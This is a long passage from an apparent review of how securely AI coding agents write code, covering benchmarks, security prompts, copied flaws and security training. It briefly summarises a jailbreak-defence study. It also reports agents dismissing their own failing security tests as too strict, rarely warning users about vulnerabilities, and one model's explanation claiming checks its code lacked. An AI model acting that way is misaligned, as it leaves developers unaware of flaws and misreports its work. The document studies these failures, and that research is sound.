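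Kimi-K3's code failed all four security tests. In its default mode, the parser it used reads names and values, but a file can also make it create other kinds of object inside the server, some of which perform actions as soon as they are created. The hidden tests uploaded archives that exploited this, causing the server to create files and contact an outside address.

Kimi-K3's code checked for damaged files but not malicious ones, an example of the benign assumption. More checks for damage would not have helped. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the parser's restricted mode and passed both sets of tests. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 took the same approach as Kimi-K3, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's code did not compile.

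### Is security only a side effect of good code?

A task from libheif, an image library, fits Wu and colleagues' explanation well. Some images in a file are derived from others, and a malicious file can contain a derived image with no source. Qwen3.8-Max wrote a loop that stops when the list of sources is empty, which blocks the attack. Nothing in the record of its work mentions malformed files. Five of the six models wrote secure code for this task, each with its own version of the check.

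The number of steps agents took also suggests that they don't secure code by considering attackers separately. If they did, secure solutions should usually take more steps than working but vulnerable ones. For most models, both took about the same number.

The disk-mounting service is a counterexample. Claude Fable 5 passed the command to the operating system as a list of parts, not as one string, and explained that it did this so "stored fields cannot inject commands". Nobody had mentioned injection, so the model considered an attack unprompted. However, command injection is a very well-known attack, and passing a list is also common good practice. Three other models used the same method.

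There is broader evidence that deliberate attention to security plays some part in producing secure code. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions to SusVibes tasks. It recorded whether the agent had identified the relevant security problem and planned a response, written a defence against it, or tested for it. All three correlated positively with passing the security tests, at 0.285 for planning, 0.469 for writing a defence and 0.199 for testing. The correlation for writing a defence is poor evidence of anticipation, since code that contains the right defence will tend to pass. The planning correlation is better evidence, but it is weak, and an easy-to-spot flaw could make both planning and success more likely.

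Wu and colleagues' security experts also examined 120 failed attempts, 20 from each model. Their findings suggest several other reasons why agents leave vulnerabilities in their code.

**Copying remembered code.** GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability, and sometimes loosened a strict check. In the libheif task, it was the only model to leave out the check for an empty list, and its code was structured like the vulnerable original. Claude Fable 5 reproduced more code word for word than any other model. But these two models also had the highest joint pass rates, so copying can't explain why the others did worse. Copying is also unlikely to explain failures on the Java scenarios, which come from companies' own code and had a joint pass rate of 17.8%, below the overall average of about 21%.

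**Treating the specification as complete.** Kimi-K3 tended to do only what the specification spelled out. When its own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes treated the test as too strict. GLM-5.3 tended to allow everything when a specification was ambiguous. These findings are compatible with Wu and colleagues' argument, since an agent that treats the specification as complete has no reason to consider attackers.

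**Gaps in knowledge.** DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the largest gaps in basic defences, such as validation that did not validate anything. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that models that scored higher on questions about secure coding also tended to write more secure code, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across ten models on short programming tasks. But knowing the principles was not enough. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and three versions of Qwen2.5-14B, all old models by late 2026, averaged between 86% and 97% on the questions. On complete web applications, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini had a joint pass rate of 34.2% and the basic Qwen model had one of 3.8%, partly because many of the applications did not work.

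Newer models can also write defences that they leave out when security is not mentioned. In LSCBench, adding a one-sentence generic reminder raised the joint pass rate by 15 to 21 points for three of the four models that Wu and colleagues retested. The reminder contained no technical information, so the models must already have been able to write those defences.

The audit does not count failures by cause, and some had little to do with security. Most of Qwen3.8-Max's failures were code that froze or ran too slowly. Even so, the evidence favours a weaker version of Wu and colleagues' claim. Agents sometimes anticipate a familiar attack without being asked, but they almost never do so when the danger depends on who will use the program and where its output will go.

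### Secure and insecure neighbours

An agent working on an existing project also reads the code around the part it is writing, and that code may be insecure. Researchers have found vulnerabilities in AI-written code since they began studying its security. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave the first version of GitHub Copilot 89 partly written programs to complete. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The researchers did not check whether the programs worked or whether an attacker could exploit the flaws.

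One experiment tested variations of a single database task. With the original prompt, 6 of 25 completions were open to SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. With a secure database function added above the gap the model had to fill, none of 18 completions was vulnerable. With an insecure function there instead, 17 of 18 were. Asking for the code "in a secure manner" didn't help, as 10 of 25 completions were vulnerable.

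Copilot in 2021 essentially continued the text in front of it, and a modern agent might be expected to judge what it reads. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested this with two sets of tasks. They kept each task the same and changed only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. If $R^+$ is the project with secure neighbouring code and $R^-$ the same project with insecure neighbouring code, the effect is

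$$\text{gap} = \Pr[\text{correct and secure} \mid R^+] - \Pr[\text{correct and secure} \mid R^-]$$

In the first set of 96 tasks, the agent wrote a new web application next to existing ones that it didn't need and the prompt didn't mention. Compared with an empty project, insecure existing applications lowered the joint pass rate by an average of 3.4 points across GLM-5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

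The second set used 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, where the agent had to read the surrounding code to fill in missing code. The average gap was 35.4 points across five models, including the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, with 91% of its solutions secure next to secure code and 42% next to insecure code. In one task from OpenSC, a smart card software project, it wrote a length check only when a neighbouring file had one.

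Memorized code can't explain these gaps, because a model has memorized the same code in both conditions. But Sun and colleagues chose tasks with very similar code elsewhere in the project, so the effect is probably smaller when an agent has no similar code to follow. They also counted a C or C++ solution as correct if the project compiled, a weaker check than LSCBench's functional tests.

The agents mainly copied flaws from neighbouring applications when those flaws fitted the task. When the neighbouring applications had flaws that could not occur in the new one, the agents' results changed little and in no consistent direction, so insecure code did not make them careless in general.

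The wording of the request changed how strongly the agents followed their surroundings:

- An instruction to follow the project's structure and style widened the gap on the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points, from between 25 and 49.
- A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap for every model. In the web tasks, it also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours, compared with the instruction to follow the project's style. The agents seemed to rely less on all existing code, good and bad.
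- A generic reminder to follow security best practices also narrowed the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote secure code every time next to secure code, but only 68% of the time next to insecure code.

Gaps of 11 to 32 points remained on the C and C++ tasks with either the warning or the reminder. A generic reminder can make an agent more careful overall, but it doesn't identify which patterns the agent encounters are unsafe.

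Sun and colleagues then questioned three of the agents about their vulnerable C and C++ solutions. When asked whether the code contained any bugs, the agents identified the specific vulnerability in 69.9% of cases on average. In a separate copy of each conversation, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way, and 76.5% of the answers cited similar, equally vulnerable code elsewhere in the project. Explanations given afterwards may not be the real cause, but these agree with the experiment's results. The 69.9% figure is harder to interpret, because asking about bugs invites the agent to find one and the researchers did not ask the same question about secure solutions.

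### Can a model be faulted for a requirement nobody stated?

A developer shouldn't have to state a requirement that any owner of the program would want and that can be met without losing functionality, although an agent that builds exactly what the specification describes has arguably done its job. That defence is weak for the configuration importer, because no honest user needs an uploaded settings file to create arbitrary objects on the server, and the restricted parser passed every functional test. Sun and colleagues likewise confirmed that each C and C++ project contained enough information to identify and fix the flaw.

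The defence is stronger for one of the server-side request forgery tasks. The software, LocalAI, runs AI models and can load files from an address that a user supplies, including files on the server's own disk. The repaired version allows only files inside the models folder, but the specification did not mention this limit, and all six agents wrote code that would read any file. That might be harmless on a laptop with one user, but on a server open to strangers it exposes passwords and keys. The right answer therefore depends on the adversary model, which the specification did not include.

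The results of an information-exposure task are even harder to judge. In syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software, the agents had to restore a group of settings that included a password. According to the specification, this group appears in the tool's diagnostic output and in its reports, which users often publish. All six agents let the password appear in both places, and Claude Fable 5 checked that the settings were displayed and reported this as correct. A careful programmer would have hidden the field because it was plainly a password, but a literal reader could have thought that the specification required exposing it.

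When an agent can't tell what the owner wants, it could ask or leave a warning. LSCBench allowed no questions and graded only the code, so an agent would have received no credit for pointing out the problem. The agents in Sun and colleagues' study could add a warning to their final message but rarely did. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the vulnerability in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three models never did. Failing to warn is easier to criticise than guessing wrong about an unstated policy, because it leaves the developer unaware that there was a decision to make.

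Some models may have been asked for secure code, though not by the user. Two unofficial copies of Claude Code's default instructions, *Claude Code System Prompt* and *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, contain a warning against introducing vulnerabilities such as command injection. Five of the six models in LSCBench ran in Claude Code with its default instructions. If the tested version contained the same warning, those models left the flaws in despite a general request for secure code.

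To judge the models fairly, we would also need to compare them with people, who wrote the original vulnerabilities. Chen, Huang and colleagues argue in *SecureVibeBench* that earlier benchmarks made such comparisons impossible because they did not recreate the situations in which developers had introduced the flaws. The 105 C and C++ tasks in *SecureVibeBench* recreate these situations. Wu and colleagues did not give their tasks to human programmers, so it is unknown whether a professional working from the same specifications would have scored above 25%.

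## What security instructions in the prompt change

LSCBench's specifications never mentioned security, and even the best agents left the vulnerability in almost three quarters of their working code. A developer can add a security instruction to the prompt. Researchers have tested four main kinds, which differ in how much the developer works out in advance. For the invoice function they might look like this:

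| Instruction | What the developer might write | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Generic reminder | "Make sure the code is secure." | Which attacks are possible and how to stop them |
| Choice of weaknesses | "Pick the relevant weakness classes from this list, then write the code." | Which classes apply and how to prevent them |
| Stated requirements | "Users may act only on their own data." | Where the rule applies in this code and how to enforce it |
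| Oracle reminder | "Avoid authorisation through a user-controlled key." | How to avoid it |

An oracle reminder names the weaknesses that the hidden tests will check, so only someone who already knows the flaws can write one.

None of these instructions is a full adversary model. Even the oracle reminder leaves out who would exploit the flaw, what they want and what access they start with. A model can add an ownership check because the prompt points to one, without reasoning about a customer who types in a neighbour's invoice number. Experiments with these prompts therefore mostly test whether a model can apply security knowledge when the prompt brings it up.

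### One extra sentence

Wu and colleagues reran four models on all 450 LSCBench tasks, adding a one-sentence instruction to each to meet the functional requirements while also being "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Joint pass rate, no reminder | Joint pass rate, with reminder | Change in functional pass rate | Secure share of working code, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
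| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points | 27% |

The reminder brought a large gain for three of the models, with almost no loss of working code. GPT-5.6 Sol improved by 21.5 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1. Wu and colleagues did not retest Claude Fable 5, which had the highest joint pass rate without a reminder.

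Most tasks still failed, and Wu and colleagues suggest that current models lack secure-coding knowledge even when reminded. The results by weakness class suggest that agents also fail when they don't recognise the threat. With the reminder, the three models that improved reached about 50% on memory safety, path handling and deserialisation. Without it, the average for deserialisation across all six models was 19%. So an agent reminded about security will quite often think of the hostile settings file. But information exposure and server-side request forgery stayed near the bottom. Leaving a password out of a published report takes very little skill, but the agent first has to realise that strangers will read the report, and it can't learn that from a request for secure code.

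### What naming the weaknesses adds

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) lets researchers compare no security reminder, a generic reminder and an oracle reminder on the same tasks. It specifies 28 server applications, including a forum, a file search and a store for credit card numbers. A model has to write each one in 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks.

Functional tests check how the application responds to ordinary requests, and then attacks written by security experts run against it. The attacks on each application cover 3.3 weakness classes on average. Some use only the public interface, while others inspect what the application leaves behind, for instance by searching its database for unprotected passwords.

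One task is to write a calculator that receives an arithmetic expression as text and returns the answer. The shortest solution passes the text to the programming language's interpreter, which will evaluate any expression but will also run any program a visitor sends instead. Secure solutions to this task were 15.1% longer than working but vulnerable ones, compared with 5.9% longer across all tasks.

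Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, lists the results that the benchmark's website had published for Claude Opus 4.5 by October 2026. Dividing the joint pass rate by the share of correct programs gives the share of correct programs that survived every attack:

$$\text{secure share} = \frac{\text{correct and secure}}{\text{correct}}$$

| Prompt | Correct | Correct and secure | Secure share of correct programs |
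|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 86.2% | 56.1% | 65% |
| Generic reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 78% |
| Oracle reminder | 80.9% | 68.6% | 85% |

The generic reminder raised the joint pass rate by about 10 points, and the oracle reminder raised it by 12.5. By naming the weaknesses, the oracle reminder made a larger share of the correct programs secure. It produced 10 more programs that were both correct and secure than the generic reminder did, but 15 fewer correct programs overall. If correctness had stayed at 86.2% and 85% of the correct programs had been secure, the joint pass rate would have been about 73%.

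Vero and colleagues call the oracle reminder unrealistic and use it to estimate the most that prompting could achieve. Even with this reminder, 15% of the correct programs that Opus 4.5 wrote were vulnerable to a kind of attack the prompt had warned about.

The effect of a generic security reminder varies between models. In early 2025, Vero and colleagues found that it considerably improved the three reasoning models they examined (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) but not the others. They concluded that strong reasoning is crucial for anticipating vulnerabilities. Strong reasoning may be necessary, but it isn't enough, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely responded to the reminder in LSCBench even at its highest reasoning setting.

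### Letting the model choose the weaknesses

A developer without an oracle could ask the model itself which weaknesses matter. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, using the SWE-Agent scaffold. They tested it on SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks that each request a feature human developers had once written with a vulnerability.

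The baseline prompt already contained a generic security reminder. In the self-selection prompt, Zhao and colleagues listed and described the benchmark's weakness classes, and the agent picked the relevant ones before writing any code. The oracle prompt named the task's weakness class.

| Prompt | Passes functional tests | Joint pass rate | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
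| Self-selection | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Oracle reminder | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

These joint pass rates correspond to 22, 27 and 28 tasks, so the differences are small. Zhao and colleagues suspect that two effects largely cancel out. The agent defends against more attacks, but it may focus so much on security that it neglects functional requirements and unusual cases.

The agent was fairly good at identifying the relevant weaknesses. It chose an average of 7.2 of the 79 classes per task, while the average task had only 1.1 relevant classes. Its choices included 67% of the relevant classes on tasks it solved securely and 56% on tasks where its code worked but was vulnerable. Seven random picks would have included about 9%. Failing to identify the relevant weakness can't be the main obstacle, though, because the joint pass rate was only 15.1% even when the prompt named it.

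A scoring fault makes small differences on this benchmark harder to trust. Endor Labs' *Recall, Not Reasoning* describes a solution that failed the task's only new security test but still counted as secure, because the scoring software checked only the total number of failures. The SusVibes team has since released a strengthened dataset. Newer models do better, though the leaderboards that show this compare agents rather than security prompts. Endor Labs' *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records in the Agent Security League* reports a joint pass rate of 22.9% for that model in the Cursor scaffold, and its *Fable 5.1 Takes the Top Spot* ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first for both functional and joint pass rates.

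Another approach is to have a separate model choose which weaknesses to warn about. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built BRACE, a scaffold in which one model predicts the likely weaknesses for a task. The scaffold checks the predictions against a small catalogue and passes the result to the model that writes the code. This is closer to a threat model than a fixed reminder is, because the warning depends on the task, but it still lists only weaknesses and does not describe the attacker. Xu and colleagues also found that simply asking for secure code substantially improved the results of all six commercial models in one comparison, so they doubt that missing knowledge alone explains insecure code.

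### Capability failures and specification failures

Farinha separates two reasons why a model may write vulnerable code. In a capability failure, the model can't implement a protection correctly. In a specification failure, it could have done so but didn't infer that the protection was required. A benchmark with hidden security requirements counts both as the same failure. If the model succeeds once the requirement is stated, the original failure was one of specification.

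In one BaxBench application, for example, a carefully chosen search pattern could keep the server busy for a very long time. Claude Opus 4.5 left this flaw in place both without a reminder and when Farinha supplied 41 security requirements, none of which mentioned the problem. Its program passed the test only with the oracle reminder, which named the weakness.

To test the idea more widely, Farinha compared code written with and without stated security requirements. The requirements came from a manual he had compiled. His software matches words in a task to topics such as input validation, then returns the requirements for those topics. The requirements specify what must be true but include no code, and the software has no access to the benchmark's tests.

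In the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 worked in Claude Code on 59 Python tasks from DualGauge, a benchmark by Patir and colleagues that tests short programs for both functionality and security.

| DualGauge result | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all security tests | 26 of 59 (44.1%) | 46 of 59 (78.0%) |
| Passes all functional tests | 25 of 59 (42.4%) | 20 of 59 (33.9%) |
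| Passes both | 12 of 59 (20.3%) | 18 of 59 (30.5%) |

Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the security gain ($p < 0.001$). The joint result is less certain. It improved on eight tasks and got worse on two. If the requirements made no difference, each of those ten changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

$$2 \cdot \frac{\binom{10}{0} + \binom{10}{1} + \binom{10}{2}}{2^{10}} = \frac{112}{1024} \approx 0.109$$

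That is too high to rule out luck.

The 78.0% figure also includes code that doesn't work. Of the 46 solutions that passed every security test, 28 failed at least one functional test. GPT-4o judged the test results and gave full security marks to two programs that had never run.

Farinha blames many of the functional failures on the tests. Of the 23 tasks that newly passed all the security tests, 17 failed a functional test. He traced seven of these failures to sensible restrictions that the tests didn't expect, four to details that the task had not stated, four to faults in the test environment, and two to errors in the generated code. He made these judgements alone, after seeing the results.

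In the second experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote code for BaxBench's 28 applications in a single framework. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 selected the requirements that applied and added them to the prompt.

| BaxBench prompt | Correct, of 28 | Correct and secure, of 28 | Secure share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Stated requirements | 21 | 18 | 86% |
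| Oracle reminder | 27 | 23 | 85% |

The stated requirements matched the oracle reminder's secure share but produced only one more usable program than the plain prompt, compared with six more for the oracle reminder. Part of the secure share's rise from 65% to 86% came from a drop in the number of correct programs. One application failed to start because the benchmark's secret key had only 11 characters. Another required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used five.

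In the login application, the requirements led the model to write code that rejected any unexpected field in a request. The functional test sent the user's name along with the email address and password, so the application rejected a legitimate user's login. A bank might accept rejecting some legitimate logins to keep unexpected data out, but a hobby club might not. Neither the task nor the requirements specified the kind of site.

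The two experiments support the claim that some failures come from the specification, but they don't show how many. Farinha left out BaxBench's generic security reminder, which had raised Opus 4.5's secure share from 65% to 78% in the published results, so much of the improvement might come from simply mentioning security. He also designed both the manual and the software he tested. No outside expert has reviewed the manual, and 33 of the 59 DualGauge tasks had already appeared in his exploratory runs.

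Unclear functional requests can lead to a similar failure. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) wrote each of 165 Python tasks at four levels of clarity, from an expert engineer's precise description to a beginner's vague one, with no security guidance at any level. Models wrote insecure code more often as the descriptions became vaguer. The researchers attribute this to unsafe assumptions models make to fill gaps. Asking the models to reason step by step or correct their own work reduced the problem.

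### What a fixed list of requirements adds to an application

A developer can also paste the same list of requirements into every prompt. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) tested this on complete web applications. He wrote 100 specifications and gave each to two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent built every application twice, once from the specification alone and once with an extra paragraph of mandatory requirements, which produced 400 applications in total.

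The paragraph covered common risks to web applications. Its instructions were to use safe database queries, hash passwords, check input, secure cookies and write error messages that reveal nothing about the server. Another instruction was to let users act only on their own resources, a rule the invoice function breaks.

Security scanners reported about a third fewer problems in the applications when the prompt included the security paragraph. The average fell from 20.2 to 13.2 findings for Claude Code and from 20.0 to 13.8 for Codex. In the code the agents wrote themselves, high-severity findings fell from 103 to 54.

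Most of the reduction was in problems such as missing security headers, weak cookie settings and overly detailed errors, which scanners can find without knowing what the application is for. Andročec did not confirm that the findings were exploitable, and scanners with default settings could easily miss a flaw that lets one customer read another's invoice. He also checked only that the applications started, so the study can't show whether the requirements broke any features, as happened in Farinha's experiments.

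The paragraph also led the agents to use more software packages written by other people. The average number that each application declared roughly doubled, from about three to more than six. High-severity warnings about known flaws in those packages rose from 198 to 344, although the number of warnings per package did not rise. As a result, the total number of high-severity findings went up even though the agents' own code improved.

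Some of the additions had no purpose. Twenty of the specifications for Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript on servers, described applications without users or accounts. Andročec compared 38 pairs of applications built from them. With the security paragraph, 36 of the 38 included a login or session package, compared with 17 without it. The agents seem to have treated some of the requirements as features to build. Another specification was for a page that greets visitors by whatever name they type, but its prompt still required password hashing. Writing an adversary model for that page would show that it has no passwords to steal.

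The number of warnings varied greatly with the choice of package. Among Node.js applications that needed password hashing, session storage or a database driver, 67 used at least one of three packages that pull in a long chain of build tools, and these averaged 5.1 high-severity warnings. The 12 that used only equivalents without such a chain had none. Andročec noticed this pattern afterwards and did not assign packages at random, so he treats it as a hypothesis. He recommends that developers name the libraries they want, check dependencies automatically and limit the requirements to what the application's trust model calls for.

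The paragraph also made the prompt longer and more detailed. Without a neutral paragraph of the same length for comparison, the study can't separate the effect of the security content from that of extra instructions in general.

### Results that point the other way

Some experiments found much smaller effects. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) asked five models to write 50 short programs each, with and without instructions to follow good security practice. The instructions reduced the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8% (162 to 152 of 250). Mistral Large improved by 12 points, while Llama 3.3 70B got worse by two. The other models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all old by the time of the April 2026 study.

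The models had specific instructions to guard against integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the space that holds it and wraps round to a small one. Results for memory allocation, where overflow matters most, hardly changed. Yet when the models reviewed their own code, they recognised 70 of 89 flaws that Blain and Noiseux's software had proved, so lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for those 70.

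The scoring may exaggerate the problem. Blain and Noiseux used software from their own company, Cobalt AI. For a function that reserves memory for $n$ items, the software checks whether any value of $n$ could overflow 32-bit arithmetic. Its adversary model is therefore an attacker who can choose $n$ freely. This assumption suits a function that reads $n$ from the internet, but not one that only trusted code calls with small numbers. Most current computers would also use 64-bit arithmetic for this calculation.

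*RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 105 Java functions from real projects. General security guidelines in the prompt helped some of the models but often led to code that didn't compile.

But model age and size don't fully explain the weak results. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) reports that security instructions reduced the vulnerability rate by 37% for Qwen3-4B, a small model, and by up to 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. The instructions helped least when security conflicted with functionality, and up to 19% of the results in those cases got worse.

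### Security in the explanation but not in the code

A model may also respond to a security instruction mainly by talking about security. *Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) studied this with four small coding models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The models wrote C++ functions from 166 sections of public requirements documents and explained each function in a few steps before writing it. They received either a plain request for C++ code or a request for secure, defensive code that mentioned input validation, memory safety and safe resource handling.

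| Measure | General prompt | Secure prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation steps about validation, memory, threats or prevention | 7.1% | 18.1% |
| Functions that contain a recognisable check | 23% | 39% |
| Functions with no recognisable check, among those whose explanation mentions one | 66.5% | 50.1% |

The secure prompt improved the code, but it changed the explanations more. In one case, the code had to validate a website's HTML. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B's explanation described checking the page's structure, scanning for harmful content and using particular libraries, but the function it wrote contained only comments and a line that marks every page as valid.

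Security talk increased no more for requirements about passwords or access than for unrelated ones. The explanations also became vaguer, with the share of steps that referred to specific code falling from 46.5% to 38.2%. Mahmud and colleagues think this fits a model that adds cautious language whenever someone tells it to be careful, without reasoning about the particular risk.

The study measured most of this by searching for words and code patterns. Two people also labelled a sample by hand, which showed that the word search missed more than half of the security-related steps, though both methods showed a change in the same direction. A function may also contain a check that the search doesn't recognise, or a different check from the one in the explanation. The models were small and often failed at the basic task, and more than a quarter of their functions were empty or placeholders. The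 study is weak evidence about leading models in late 2026, but it is a good reason not to treat a fluent paragraph about attackers as proof that a model used it when writing the code.

### Asking a model to imagine the attack

A prompt can ask a model to think about attackers before it does anything else. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Driven Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation for Robust Language Models*, tested this for answers to users, not for code. Their method, published in January, has three steps:

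1. The model reads the user's query $x$ and imagines scenarios $s$ in which the query could draw out an inappropriate answer.
2. It works out defences $d$ against those scenarios.
3. It reads the query again and writes the answer $y$ with both in mind.

The 2025 version of the paper expresses this as a product of probabilities:

$$p(s, d, y \mid x) = p(s \mid x)\; p(d \mid s, x)\; p(y \mid x, s, d)$$

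The equation shows the order of the steps, since each depends on everything before it. The equation holds for any text a model writes in three parts, so evidence that the method works has to come from the experiments.

Rashid and colleagues report that almost no jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) succeeded across four models and four benchmarks. The models refused outright in at most 4% of cases and answered 92% to 99% of adversarial questions correctly.

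This is closer to adversarial reasoning than a generic reminder, because the model has to describe an attack. But the attacker it imagines is the person typing the query. In the invoice function, the attacker is a later customer, so a model that only looked for bad intentions in the developer's request would find nothing wrong. The 2025 version also says the method can help when the model imagines the wrong scenario, because thinking about attacks makes it more cautious. If so, good results don't show that the model identified the right attacker.

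As of early December 2026, searches of arXiv find no controlled test of including a full threat model in a code-generation prompt. Such a test would compare code written with and without a description of the assets, trust boundaries, likely attackers and their access. Farinha's software can use some of this kind of information, returning different requirements depending on an application's exposure, its sensitive data and the harm a breach would cause. But the benchmarks don't provide that information, so he used the medium setting for every task.

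LocalAI, a program in LSCBench, loads files from an address supplied by the user. An oracle reminder might lead the agent to restrict which files LocalAI can open, but the agent could tell whether that restriction is needed only from a description of who can send LocalAI an address.

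## Training on fixed examples and training against an attacker

A threat model in a prompt helps only with the task it accompanies, whereas training could help with every task. What a model learns in training depends on the signal that separates good outputs from bad ones. Researchers have tried four main kinds, and a faulty invoice function could slip past any of them:

| Training signal | What earns a good score | How the faulty invoice function could still score well |
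|---|---|---|
| Labelled secure and insecure code | Code that resembles the secure examples | It resembles them in everything except the ownership check |
| A static analyser's verdict | No warnings | The analyser has no rule about who owns an invoice |
| A learned vulnerability score | A second model rates the code as secure | The second model overlooks the missing check |
| An attack that is actually run | The attack fails | Nobody tries a neighbour's invoice number |

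A static analyser searches code for known patterns of flaws without running it. Only the fourth signal depends on how the code behaves when attacked.

### Labelled code: SVEN and SafeCoder

SVEN, which Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev published in 2023, steers a model with learned prefixes and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. A prefix is a set of numbers that goes in front of the prompt. One prefix steers the model towards secure code and another towards vulnerable code. SafeCoder (2024) fine-tunes the model on 465 security examples from 23 weakness classes, mixed with ordinary instructions. It stores what it learns in an adapter, a small set of added parameters.

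*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji et al., January 2026) tested how well this training holds up when the comments in a prompt change. It first used the methods' own benchmarks, which use the static analyser CodeQL. With its secure prefix, SVEN on the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model wrote secure code 93.7% of the time. Rewriting the comments as a novice's informal questions lowered that rate by 9 points, and reversing their security advice, for example from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation", lowered it by 13. SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B started at 89.0% and fell by 2.7 and 8.4 points with the same two changes.

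The reversed comments are instructions to write insecure code, so a model that follows them may still be able to write secure code. But instruction-following can't fully explain the results, because with SVEN's insecure prefix the same comments raised the share of secure code from 35.2% to 46.3%. The unfamiliar wording apparently weakened both prefixes, which suggests that SVEN's control over security depended on the style of the prompts it was trained on.

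Tessa and colleagues then ran the code on Python tasks whose tests check both function and security. CodeQL classified 66.3% of SVEN's expected outputs and 64.8% of SafeCoder's as secure, but only 5.8% and 3.0% passed the tests. With the informal questions, the pass rates fell to 2.1% and 1.3%, partly because SafeCoder returned no code more than half the time. A third method, PromSec, revises prompts until an analyser reports no more problems. CodeQL classified 98.5% of its programs as secure, although 60.0% of them did not work.

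The low pass rates are weaker evidence against security training than they seem, because the comparison doesn't include the same models without that training. The models were weak even before security training. The 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen solved 14.0% of ordinary programming problems at the first attempt, and 11.7% with SVEN's secure prefix. The audit is stronger evidence that a static analyser can give high scores to code that doesn't run.

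### What fine-tuned detectors learn from labels

Researchers also use labelled code to train models that review programs. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked whether such models learn to recognise the flaw itself or the kind of code in which it tends to appear. They built two datasets around the same 24,747 vulnerable C and C++ functions. The non-vulnerable examples were repaired versions of those functions in one dataset and unrelated functions from the same projects in the other.

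The researchers fine-tuned five open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The results for Qwen3-8B illustrate the overall pattern. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed functions a model flags and the share of sound ones it clears, so guessing scores 50%.

| Sound functions in training | Sound functions in the test | Flawed functions flagged | Sound functions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
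|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 84.4% | 22.8% | 80.8% |
| Unrelated | Repaired | 97.5% | 94.4% | 51.5% |
| Repaired | Repaired | 72.4% | 62.5% | 55.0% |

The model that seemed to perform well when tested against unrelated functions flagged nearly every repaired function as flawed. It had learned to recognise the kinds of functions that often contain flaws, which is of little use to a developer who wants to know whether a repair worked.

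Both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, so the detection rate should hardly have changed between the first two rows. The jump to 97.5% suggests that the two test sets differ and that the training data included some of the second set's functions. The last row avoids this problem because each function and its repair stayed on the same side of the split between training and test, and its result is still close to guessing.

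Huang and colleagues call this failure the Semantic Trap and looked for two further symptoms. First, harmless changes, such as new variable names or code that never runs, did lower the scores. Second, models did better when the repair changed more of the text, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation was statistically significant for all five models but always below 0.1, so the size of the change accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

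Training on explanations didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.4 was given the correct labels and wrote step-by-step reasoning for every example, and the models learned to reason this way before giving a verdict. Qwen3-8B then flagged only 43.0% of the repaired functions, but it also caught only 49.3% of the flawed ones, for a balanced accuracy of 53.2%. The models' explanations often misread the order in which code runs or made up how library functions behave.

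Some of the failures may come from the datasets rather than the models. The labels in the three public collections behind the datasets are more than 50% accurate, so almost half could still be wrong. The models also received one function at a time, which often isn't enough to tell whether an attacker controls the input. A low score could therefore come from poor reasoning about an attacker or from missing information about one.

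### A learned vulnerability score

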